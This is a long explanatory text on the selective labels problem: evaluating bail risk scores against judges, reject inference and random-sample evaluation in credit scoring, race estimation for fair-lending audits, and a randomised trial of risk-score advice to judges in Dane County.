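In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known comparison between judges and an algorithm. They had records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a model to predict who would miss a court date. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, the study dealt with the jailed defendants by using the random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency. It then tried several assumptions about the people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed.

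The researchers simulated two policies in which the algorithm chose whom to jail. If the jailing rate had stayed the same, crime could have fallen by up to 24.7%. If crime had stayed the same, the jailing rate could have fallen by up to 41.9%. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. Both policies could also have reduced racial disparities in jailing. The simulations assume that the algorithm makes the decisions, so the results don't predict what would happen if judges only received its advice.

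The algorithm did better than the judges because they ranked defendants' risk poorly. The extra defendants whom strict judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release. Judges also tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of what a judge adds to the recorded facts is noise.

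But a judge may have aims other than getting defendants to court. She might jail a man because she fears he will attack his wife, even though he would certainly attend court, or release an unreliable defendant so that he can keep his job. An evaluator who counts only missed court dates will treat both decisions as mistakes. New York was a good place to study partly because its law left so little room for other aims, but judges do not always keep to the law's aims. Kleinberg and colleagues found that concern for defendants' jobs or marriages could not explain their results, though they could not check every possible motive.

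UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the same data using a method that Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers on the Australian loan study, had developed to address this objection. The method starts from an imaginary judge who predicts risk accurately, knows some things that the records omit and follows her own preferences. If no such judge could have made the recorded decisions, the real judge must be making systematic errors of prediction. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the New York judges made such errors. Automating the decisions in which the errors occurred produced better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether automating all decisions would also be better depended on what the policymaker wanted, so the case for complete automation is weaker than it appears from the two headline figures.

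### The judge who releases everybody

An evaluator would learn most from a judge who released every defendant, because her cases would show how the whole population behaves. No judge in New York did, although some released 85% or more. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, estimate the misconduct rate this "supremely lenient" judge would have seen. They plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released. If judges who released 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants had misconduct rates of 24%, 26% and 28%, a straight line through those points would reach 30% at full release. In practice, the researchers fit a more flexible curve.

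Arnold and colleagues use the method to study racial discrimination by algorithms. Risk scores are often higher on average for Black defendants than for white ones, but the difference could reflect real differences in misconduct as well as bias in the data. They therefore compare Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning that they would behave the same way if released, and count any remaining gap in scores as discrimination. This is one of several definitions of fairness that usually cannot all be met at once. The dispute over COMPAS, another risk score for defendants, involves the same conflict.

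Such a gap can arise even if the algorithm never sees anyone's race. Suppose police and prosecutors have treated Black people more harshly, so that among defendants with equal misconduct potential, Black defendants have 0.5 more past convictions on average. If the algorithm adds 4 percentage points of risk for each conviction, their scores will be 2 points too high. For any score that is a weighted sum of inputs, the total gap is

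Δ = Σ Γₖ × βₖ,

where Γₖ is the racial difference in input k among people with the same misconduct potential, and βₖ is the weight that the algorithm gives to that input. To remove the gap, the researchers subtract Γₖ from the inputs of Black defendants (here, 0.5 from each person's number of convictions) and refit the model.

Calculating Γₖ requires only a few averages, not each jailed defendant's misconduct potential. The averages are the misconduct rate for all defendants and the relationship of misconduct to race and to each input. The researchers extrapolate each one to a release rate of 100%.

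One study applied the method to New York City arraignments between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 72% of the defendants, and 30% of those released missed a court date or were arrested again. A conventional model, trained on released defendants, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The adjusted model removed this gap and had a 12.1% lower squared error.

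In an earlier study of New York bail, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found that their algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with identical misconduct potential.

Arnold and colleagues describe the gain in both fairness and accuracy as a rare "free lunch". Almost all the accuracy gain came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which reduced the error by about 12.5% on its own and barely changed the racial gap. Removing the gap then slightly reduced accuracy. The error estimates also depend on the extrapolated averages, so they aren't an independent check on the extrapolation. A court might object to the remedy because it adjusts people's inputs according to their race, and Arnold and colleagues call its legal standing unclear.

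### When judges overrule the advice

In many courts, judges receive a risk score from an algorithm and may ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges who override the algorithm improve on it. They studied 37,855 cases, involving 27,503 defendants and 62 judges, in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

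A judge might overrule the algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she wants to release more or fewer people. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they found the risk score that 80% of all defendants fall below. They then extrapolated across judges, as in the New York study, to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if everyone below that score were released. If the defendants the judge released have a higher misconduct rate than this estimate, her choices are less accurate than the algorithm's.

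On average, the judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 10% did better. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a random draw would have at the same release rate, but this estimate is much less certain (95% confidence interval roughly 41% to 97%). The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to reliably identify which judges did better or worse. Still, performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so the differences between judges are not just luck.

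The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct particularly well. They also became harsher after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, includes a graph showing that the worse judges' release rate fell by about 12 percentage points after such a case. The better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

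Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those whom the judges released. They conclude that the city could lower its misconduct rate by releasing everybody. This result is easy to misread, because the number of people committing misconduct would rise. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct under the existing system, and nearly 15 would do so if the judges released all 100.

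The comparison also includes only judges who had seen the advice, so it can't show whether the advice improved their decisions. That requires a comparison with judges who did not see it, as in the Wisconsin trial.

### Judges who differ in skill

Many leniency designs assume that judges agree about who is riskier and differ only in how much risk they accept before jailing someone. A strict judge would then jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus some others, which economists call monotonicity. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues use a weaker version, average monotonicity. It requires that, for each person, judges who make a given decision more often overall are, on average, more likely to make it in that person's case.

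*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) shows how judges can violate even the weaker version. In its example, each judge hears 1,000 negligence cases, 600 involving negligent people and 400 involving diligent people. The first judge finds 570 of the negligent people and 20 of the diligent people liable. The third judge, who is much less accurate, finds 330 negligent people and 180 diligent people liable. The first judge looks harsher because she finds 590 people liable and the third finds only 510, but she is much less likely to find a diligent person liable.

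A researcher who uses these judges to measure the effect of being found liable could get the sign wrong. In the example, a finding of liability raises a diligent person's chance of being negligent in future from 10% to 20%. If we also assume that it has no effect on negligent people, the first judge's caseload will produce 16 fewer negligent people in future than the third's, because she wrongly punishes 160 fewer diligent people. She also makes 80 more findings of liability. Dividing −16 by 80 gives an estimate that each finding lowers the chance of future negligence by 20 percentage points, even though no finding lowers that chance for anyone.

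Bail judges seem to differ in skill in this way. In the override study, the misconduct rate for a judge at the 90th percentile was 6.6 percentage points higher than for one at the 10th percentile, and judges who released more people did not have higher misconduct rates. Angelova and colleagues therefore avoid the monotonicity assumption. They assume only that the average relationship between judges' release rates and misconduct rates continues up to full release. This is an advantage, but the estimate can still mislead if the most lenient judges are also the most skilled, because their low misconduct rates will make the estimated rate at full release too low.

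Judges can also affect misconduct after deciding to release someone. The better judges more often required counselling or treatment for substance abuse. If those conditions help, some of these judges' apparent skill at prediction may come from helping defendants. Leniency designs assume that judges affect the outcome only through the decision under study, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that cash bail doesn't change the behaviour of people who are released, but that evidence doesn't show whether treatment does.

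### Who gets which judge

Cases are rarely assigned to judges purely at random. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a core group of judges covered the daytime shifts while others filled in at nights and weekends. If police make different kinds of arrests at night, a night judge's defendants will differ from a day judge's even under a fair rota. The researchers therefore compared judges within the same shifts and periods, and found that the defendants' recorded characteristics were then balanced across judges. This check can't cover characteristics that the court never recorded, so an evaluator needs to know how the court office actually assigns cases.

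The adjustment also assumes that a judge who is lenient on one shift is lenient on others. But strictness can change for reasons unrelated to the defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges care only about misconduct. An average over the whole period would hide the change in strictness.

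Small caseloads make leniency hard to measure. If a judge hears only ten cases, each decision moves her measured release rate by 10 percentage points, and she may look lenient simply because she drew easy defendants. The differences between defendants that random assignment was supposed to cancel out then bias the estimate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's leniency for each case using only her other cases. Contraction has the same problem if an evaluator picks the most lenient judge by release rate in a small sample.

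### Beyond the most lenient judge

Even if the court assigns cases well, the data stop at the most lenient judge, so the misconduct rate under full release has to be extrapolated. The override study estimates that rate at 14.7%. Since 15.9% of the 83% of defendants who were released committed misconduct, the estimate implies that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have done so. That is surprisingly low, given that the judges jailed a larger share of the people with high risk scores. But the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and because so few defendants were jailed, a small error in the overall rate produces a large error in theirs. At the top of the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate, the rate among jailed defendants would be about 20%.

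The main finding depends less on extending the line past the most lenient judge. At the lower risk scores, at least one judge usually released everybody, so the researchers could observe the misconduct rate directly, whatever that judge's skill. They also repeated the analysis with the line ending at the most lenient judge for each score, and assumed best and worst cases for everyone that judge would have detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without using the assignment of judges, best and worst cases would have put that share anywhere between 0% and 98%.

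These methods only work when decision-makers disagree. If a bank applies one credit-score cutoff to every applicant, it has no lenient loan officer whose borrowers could be used to estimate how the refused applicants would have repaid.

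## Credit scoring and the applicants who were refused

Lenders were working on this problem decades before computer scientists named it selective labels in 2017. They had a financial reason to, because they lose money on bad loans. A credit scorecard is a statistical model that uses facts about an applicant to predict their chance of default. Lenders replace their scorecards from time to time, but they build each new one using data on people whom the earlier ones approved, so the outcomes for refused applicants are missing every time.

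Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The earliest study surveyed in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) dates from 1989. By 1993 the statisticians Hand and Henley had published *Can reject inference ever work?* Kiefer and Larson (2004) took up the question in a working paper for an American bank regulator.

### Six ways to fill the gap

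The lender with 1,000 applicants can illustrate the simpler methods. It lent to 600 of them, and 60 defaulted. It refused 100 people in group A, where 5% of borrowers defaulted, and 300 in group B, where 20% of borrowers defaulted.

The crudest method is to count every refused applicant as a defaulter, which brings the total number of defaulters to 460. This assumes that the lender never turns away a good borrower. It raises the default rate from 5% to 24% in group A and from 20% to 68% in group B, so a scorecard trained on these labels will largely repeat the old refusals.

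A lender can instead fit a model to its borrowers and extrapolate it to the people it refused. This adds 65 defaults, for a total of 125, the same as weighting gave. It also relies on the same assumption, that refused applicants would repay as well as approved ones with the same recorded features. Some lenders then convert the predicted chances into yes-or-no labels with a hard cutoff. If the cutoff is 15%, everyone refused in group B is labelled a defaulter and nobody refused in group A is, so the total jumps to 360. Parcelling avoids this jump by sorting refused applicants into bands by score and labelling a random share of each band as defaulters, usually a larger share than among borrowers in that band. If the analyst makes it 1.5 times as large, the total is about 158, but she has to guess that multiplier.

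Reweighting, which credit scorers often call augmentation, gives more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants. It uses the inverse propensities described earlier and assumes that the records contain every relevant reason for refusal.

Selection models, which the economist James Heckman introduced in the 1970s, are designed to avoid that assumption. One equation predicts approval and another predicts default, but neither fully explains its outcome. Suppose a loan officer approves some people whom the first equation expected her to refuse, and they default less often than the second equation predicts. She probably noticed something good about them that the records omit. Refused applicants with the same recorded features are then probably riskier than they look, so the model raises their predicted risk. This adjustment assumes that the unexplained parts of the two equations follow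 a joint normal distribution. In practice, it also requires some recorded fact that affects approval but not default. If software makes every decision by following a score exactly, there are no unexpected approvals to learn from.

In self-labelling, a model trained on borrowers scores the refused applicants, and the lender treats its most confident predictions as actual outcomes. The lender adds those applicants to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. This assumes that the model's confident predictions are correct, even for applicants unlike any borrower in the original data. If some are wrong, the lender trains the next version of the model on those errors.

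Many refused applicants borrow from another lender, and a credit bureau records whether they repay. The lender that refused them can use these records to estimate whether they would have repaid its own loan, but the terms may have been different. A man who fell behind on a loan at 30% interest might have kept up at 10%, and a person whom every lender refused has no such record. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, examined this practice with a nationally representative sample of bureau records. They found that ignoring refused applicants made forecasts of default significantly less accurate but hardly affected how well the scores separated good borrowers from bad ones, and that validating a score on accepted applicants alone can be misleading.

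### Lenders that approved people they would normally refuse

Most studies of reject inference test their methods on borrowers, which cannot show whether the guesses about refused applicants were right. A proper test needs a lender that has approved people regardless of their scores. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) uses data from a lender that occasionally accepted nearly everyone for this purpose. Of its 12,208 applicants, 35% were classed as bad borrowers because the lender sent their accounts for debt recovery within 12 months. The lender also recorded which applicants it would normally have refused, and these were about a third of the total.

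At the lender's usual standard, a model built only from acceptable applicants predicted everyone's repayment as well as a model built from all applicants, so reject inference had nothing to correct. Nearly 30% of the acceptable applicants were bad borrowers, which gave the model plenty of bad loans to learn from.

The researchers therefore simulated stricter lenders. They built an approval score from the 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh ones, and in the strictest case treated only the top fifth as approved. A model trained on that fifth correctly classified 70.2% of a test sample drawn from all applicants, compared with 73.7% for a model trained on everyone. Reject inference could therefore have added about 3.5 percentage points, but none of the methods tested improved accuracy. Reweighting lowered it to 69.2%. A Heckman-type model scored 69.8%, compared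 with 70.1% for the same kind of model without the correction, and combining the two methods gave 56.8%.

Banasik and Crook's counts show what went wrong with reweighting. The training data included 167 approved applicants who looked on paper like people the lender would refuse, and reweighting used them to represent all 5,157 applicants the lender did refuse. Their weighted records imply that roughly 16% of the refused applicants were bad borrowers, but the real figure was 39%.

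A much simpler correction would have worked better. If the lender had known what share of all applicants would repay and set its cutoff to match, the model trained on the top fifth would have been right 72.6% of the time, a gain of 2.4 of the 3.5 points available. The model ranked applicants fairly well but underestimated how risky they were as a group, much as in the bureau study.

Kozodoi and colleagues had a more modern dataset from Monedo, an online lender, covering small loans in Spain. It included 39,579 approved applicants, 18,047 refused ones and 1,967 whom Monedo had approved at random, without scoring. It was also far more detailed, with 2,409 features for each person. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the ordinary loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the random ones.

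The researchers trained scorecards with different forms of reject inference and tested them all on the random sample.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Chance of ranking a bad borrower as riskier than a good one | Bad loans if the lender approves the safest 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Label them all bad | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit bureau score | 79.8% | 25.1% |
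| Hard cutoff | 80.3% | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 80.4% | 24.0% |
| Heckman-type model (best version) | 80.3% | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' self-labelling | 81.7% | 22.1% |

Most of the established methods made almost no difference, and some did harm. The researchers' own version of self-labelling did best, but it reduced the share of bad loans by only 1.8 percentage points. It did better partly because it is selective about whom it labels. It first discards refused applicants who are very unlike any borrower, since guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are very similar to borrowers, since they add little. A deliberately simple model then labels only the clearest remaining cases, marking more of them bad than good. The process continues until the scorecard's estimated performance stops improving.

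### Scoring the scorecard on everybody

Kozodoi and colleagues found a larger gain in correcting the evaluation. In a simulation where they knew all the outcomes, testing a scorecard only on approved applicants suggested that about 1% of the loans it approved would go bad, when the true figure was 21%.

The proposed remedy, Bayesian evaluation, puts the refused applicants back into the test set with random labels. The evaluator first gives each of them a probability of default, usually the score from the lender's existing scorecard. She then draws a label for each person, so that someone with a 30% probability is labeled a defaulter in about 30% of the draws. She calculates the new scorecard's performance as if these labels were real, then repeats the process with new draws until the average performance stops changing much.

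In our example, the vendor's model would approve 550 existing borrowers, of whom 44 defaulted, and 100 people the lender refused. Suppose the lender's old scores put 50 of those 100 at a 10% risk of default and the other 50 at 30%. The random draws will then average 5 + 15 = 20 defaults among them, so the model's estimated default rate is 64/650, or 9.8%. An evaluator could calculate that without the draws, but they are useful for measures that depend on all the labels at once, such as how well a score ranks people.

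The probabilities come from a scorecard that also lacks repayment data on refused applicants, and repeating the draws does not correct them. If the refused applicants were twice as risky as their old scores suggest, the vendor's default rate would be 84/650, or 12.9%. In the researchers' simulation, Bayesian evaluation still missed the true share of bad loans by about 9 percentage points, compared with 20 for testing on approved applicants.

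It did much better on Monedo's data. Its typical error in forecasting the share of bad loans was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for testing on approved applicants, 3.2 for reweighting and 11.7 for a doubly robust estimator that the researchers had adapted for lending. This may be partly because Monedo's software made its decisions automatically, which left less room for unrecorded reasons for a decision. At a bank whose staff often overrule the score, the old scores would be a worse guide to refused applicants.

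Better forecasts are worth money because a lender uses them to decide how many people to approve. If it underestimates defaults, it will approve too many. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that choosing the approval rate with Bayesian evaluation would earn up to 5.67 cents more per dollar lent than choosing it with older methods, and that their self-labelling would earn up to 2.07 cents more than ignoring refused applicants. *Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, gives 5.76 cents instead of 5.67.

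The 2024 version also describes the gain from evaluation as an improvement of about 8% in profit, or $29.27 on an average loan of $375. These numbers do not fit together well. The $29.27 is 7.8% of the loan, so the 8% seems to be a share of the money lent, not of profit. A gain of 5.67 cents per dollar would also come to only $21 on that loan. All of these are simulated profits, using loan terms based on American statistics. The ordering is more believable than the amounts, since Banasik and Crook also found more to gain from setting the right cutoff than from reject inference.

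### The price of a random sample

Both studies could check their methods only because a lender had knowingly made some bad loans. The cost of such loans can be roughly estimated from the loan terms in Kozodoi and colleagues' study. A borrower who repays $375 with 17.33% interest earns the lender $65. If the lender recovers half of the $440 a defaulter owes, it loses $155. It therefore breaks even when 65/(65 + 155), or about 30%, of borrowers default.

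Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If it approved 30%, and 39% of those loans went bad compared with 66% of the random loans, then about 78% of the people it refused would have defaulted. A loan to one of them would have lost $107 on average.

Suppose a similar lender receives 50,000 applications, refuses 35,000 and then approves a random 2% of those, or 700 people. It would lose about $75,000, which is $5 for each of its 15,000 ordinary loans. The lender could then estimate the default rate among refused applicants to within about 3 percentage points. Without the sample, that rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The sample covers its cost if better evaluation is worth at least a quarter of the $21 per loan above. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many loans and cost about $300,000.

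The lender can save money by sampling mostly from people just below its cutoff. If 35% of them default, it loses an average of only $12 per loan. The lender is also most likely to change its mind about these people. If only 20% default, it earns an average of $21 per loan and should start approving them. It should still approve a few people far below the cutoff and record everyone's chance of selection, so that it can weight the results correctly.

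These figures are only a guide. On the same terms, Monedo's ordinary loans would have lost money too, so its real terms were probably different. The sample also goes out of date when the economy or the mix of applicants changes.

A manager may object to losing money on purpose, but a lender that never tests its refusals may be turning away good customers without knowing it. The ethical objection is more serious. If 78% of these borrowers default, the experiment will leave many of them with debt collectors and a damaged credit record, and they may never learn that they would normally have been refused. Everyone in the sample asked for a loan, and the other 22% get one they could repay, but this does little to reduce the harm to those who default.

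A lender can reduce the harm by keeping the loans small, telling borrowers about the experiment, going easy on those who fall behind and excluding people who plainly cannot afford the payments. Some of these safeguards weaken the evidence, because gentler collection may change how people repay and the lender learns nothing about the people it excludes. The lottery may also seem unfair because it gives one applicant a loan and refuses another with the same record, although the lender would otherwise refuse both.

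Reject inference poses an ethical problem even when the lender grants no loans at random, because the lender must keep data on people it turned away. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that this raises difficult privacy questions.

### Fair lending when nobody records race

Missing outcomes also make discrimination harder to detect. One common test checks whether people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in every group. If an evaluator looks only at approved applicants, that approval rate is 100% in every group, no matter whom the lender refused. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that, for this measure and two others, equality among approved applicants does not guarantee equality among all applicants.

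In the United States, the evaluator often doesn't know the applicants' race either. Mortgage lenders generally have to record it, but federal rules mostly forbid other lenders to ask. Regulators and researchers therefore estimate it from surnames and addresses, using census figures. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, rests on this formula:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

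Suppose that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and that a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where they live. It also assumes that the applicants resemble the general population, which may be wrong if a lender attracts mostly well-off customers.

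Even with perfectly accurate probabilities of each applicant's race, an evaluator can mismeasure the gap between a lender's refusal rates for Black and white applicants. A pool of Black and white applicants might include 1,000 people who each have a 70% chance of being Black and 1,000 who each have a 10% chance. The evaluator can count everyone above 50% as Black and everyone else as white, or she can weight each person by probability, so that someone with a 70% chance counts as 0.7 of a Black applicant and 0.3 of a white one. The table compares two lenders, one that refuses 30% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants, and one that ignores race but refuses 30% of the first group and 20% of the second.

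| Gap in refusal rates, in percentage points | True gap | Sorting | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that treats the races differently | 10 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Lender that treats the neighbourhoods differently | 6.25 | 10 | 6.25 |

Sorting understates the first gap and overstates the second. Weighting measures the second correctly but misses most of the first, because it assumes that people with the same surname and neighbourhood are refused equally often regardless of race. It therefore works worst when a lender treats such people differently because of their race, which is the most blatant kind of discrimination.

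Whether a gap like the second lender's is illegal depends on the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a policy that is neutral on paper can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and has no legitimate business justification. American regulators have largely abandoned this doctrine. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, removed disparate-impact liability from the regulations under the main federal law against credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims.

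The change may not last. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the parts of the rule that they say weaken protection (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) reopened the proposal for comment and added further deletions, but it had not yet made them final.

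Lenders still have reasons to measure these gaps. Fourteen state attorneys general have said they will keep enforcing civil-rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are challenging in federal court (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Under the federal rule, a lender that deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race is still discriminating intentionally, according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026).

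### What other fields can copy

Any deployer can keep records of the cases it refused, test a new system on everyone it will be used to assess, and check the predicted level of risk separately from the ranking. Some can also take a random sample. A welfare office that uses software to flag suspicious claims could investigate a few unflagged ones at random, which would take up staff time and inconvenience some claimants but would not leave anyone in debt.

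Rankings may not hold up under selection as well in other fields as they did in these loan studies. In the electrocardiogram study, the models ranked untested patients worse than chance because doctors had decided whom to test using signs that were not in the models' data.

Lenders also have an unusually clear outcome to measure. The two studies drew the line between good and bad borrowers in different places, but a lender sees every missed payment, whoever misses it. Police records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer found, and no event as clear as a missed payment records a person's need for care. Taking a random sample of cases doesn't help if the record measures the wrong thing.

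A lender also bears much of the cost of its own experiment and can limit it by lending less. If a court released defendants at random, much of the harm would fall on the victims of any crimes those defendants committed. Some researchers have therefore randomised whether the judge sees the software's advice, and left the decision to the judge.

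## Randomised trials of advice to judges

In these trials, a court randomly selects the cases in which the judge sees the software's recommendation. The judge still makes every decision about bail or release, so a trial is possible even where the law forbids automatic decisions. The trial tests whether the advice improves decisions, which an accurate risk score does not guarantee.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran the first trial to test an algorithmic risk score on a judge's real cases, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Their paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, mentions two older experiments, in Manhattan and Philadelphia, that tested bail guidelines on judges.

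The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date and of a new offence from 1 to 6, with a separate flag for violence. For example, a 20-year-old with a pending charge and no other record gets 2 points for his age and 3 for the charge, and those 5 points convert to a rating of 4 for new offences. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release on a signed promise to return.

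A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. Prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into, because only the clerk knew which numbers were coming. In both groups the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job or family. The court assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

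The trial measures the judge's order, which doesn't always determine whether the defendant stays in jail. Some defendants pay bail and leave, while others stay in jail despite a signature bond, for instance because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

### Why the unknown part cancels

The court sees a judge's mistaken releases but not her unnecessary bail orders, so the share of her decisions that are wrong is unknown, with or without the AI advice. But Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that a randomised trial can measure how much the advice changes that share.

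In a hypothetical trial, a judge hears 1,000 cases without the AI's advice and 1,000 with it. Nobody knows how many people in each group would not be arrested again if she released them, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups.

| Cases per 1,000 | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested (wrong) | 200 | 190 | −10 |
| Released, no new arrest (right) | 500 | 530 | +30 |
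| Unnecessary bail (wrong) | N − 500 | N − 530 | −30 |

Each of the N people either went free or got bail unnecessarily, so the number of unnecessary bail orders is N minus the number who went free. N could be anything from 530 to 800, so without the advice the judge may have set unnecessary bail for as few as 30 people or as many as 300. The advice reduced that number by 30 whatever N is. It also prevented 10 mistaken releases, so wrong decisions fell by 40 per 1,000.

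In the notation used earlier, where D = 1 means cash bail and Y(0) is the outcome without it, the share of cases with unnecessary bail is

P(Y(0) = 0, D = 1) = P(Y(0) = 0) − P(Y(0) = 0, D = 0).

The first term on the right is the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one group's equation from the other's. The court can observe the second term because it covers only people who were released. Unlike the comparisons of strict and lenient judges, this method works with a single judge and needs no extrapolation to a judge who releases everybody. It also works when the judge had reasons that were never recorded.

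### What the advice changed in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, each a person's first arrest during the study.

| | Judge did not see the advice (943 cases) | Judge saw the advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Judge released, software recommended bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
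| Judge set bail, software recommended release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

When the judge had not seen the software's recommendation, the decision still matched it in 70% of cases. Counting only how often decisions match the advice would therefore greatly overstate its influence. Seeing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2). The advice mainly changed which people got bail, since the share granted bail was almost the same without it (25.2%) and with it (25.6%).

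These changes produced no detectable gain in accuracy, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new offence or a new violent offence. Imai and colleagues published an earlier version of the data, and its counts illustrate the subtraction for new offences. Without the advice, the judge released 211 people who were arrested again and 494 who were not. With it, the figures were 202 and 503. Mistaken releases fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases, and unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 points, so wrong decisions fell by 1.7 points in total.

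The margin of error on that figure is about 7 points either way. If the advice only ever moved the judge towards the software's recommendation, it changed about 6 decisions in every 100, so a simple comparison of this size might have missed the improvement even if every change corrected a mistake. Adjusting for defendants' characteristics can narrow the margin, and Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but the lack of a detectable gain is still weak evidence that the advice was useless.

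The data also covered only about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. With all the cases, the margin in the simple comparison would shrink to between 4 and 5 points.

The researchers also looked for kinds of cases in which the judge should see the advice. The best rule they found was to show it only when the software had flagged a risk of violence and the other two scores were fairly high. That rule would have reduced wrong decisions by only about 1 percentage point.

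### Could the software do better alone?

Judges made every bail decision in the trial. But the researchers knew what the software would have recommended in each case, so they could calculate bounds on how well it would have performed deciding alone.

As with the lender and the vendor's model, only the cases where the judge and the software disagree matter. In cases where the judge did not see the advice, the software would have set bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and the court knows how they behaved. It would have released another 89 people for whom the judge set bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without bail.

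Suppose 30% of the 195 were arrested again, which is the rate among everyone the judge released in that group. The software would then have set unnecessary bail for the other 137. It could have spared at most 89 people unnecessary bail, so it would have set unnecessary bail for at least 48 more people than the judge did. That conclusion would change only if at least 106 of the 195 (54%) had been arrested again. The effect on mistaken releases is much less clear, ranging from 58 fewer to 31 more.

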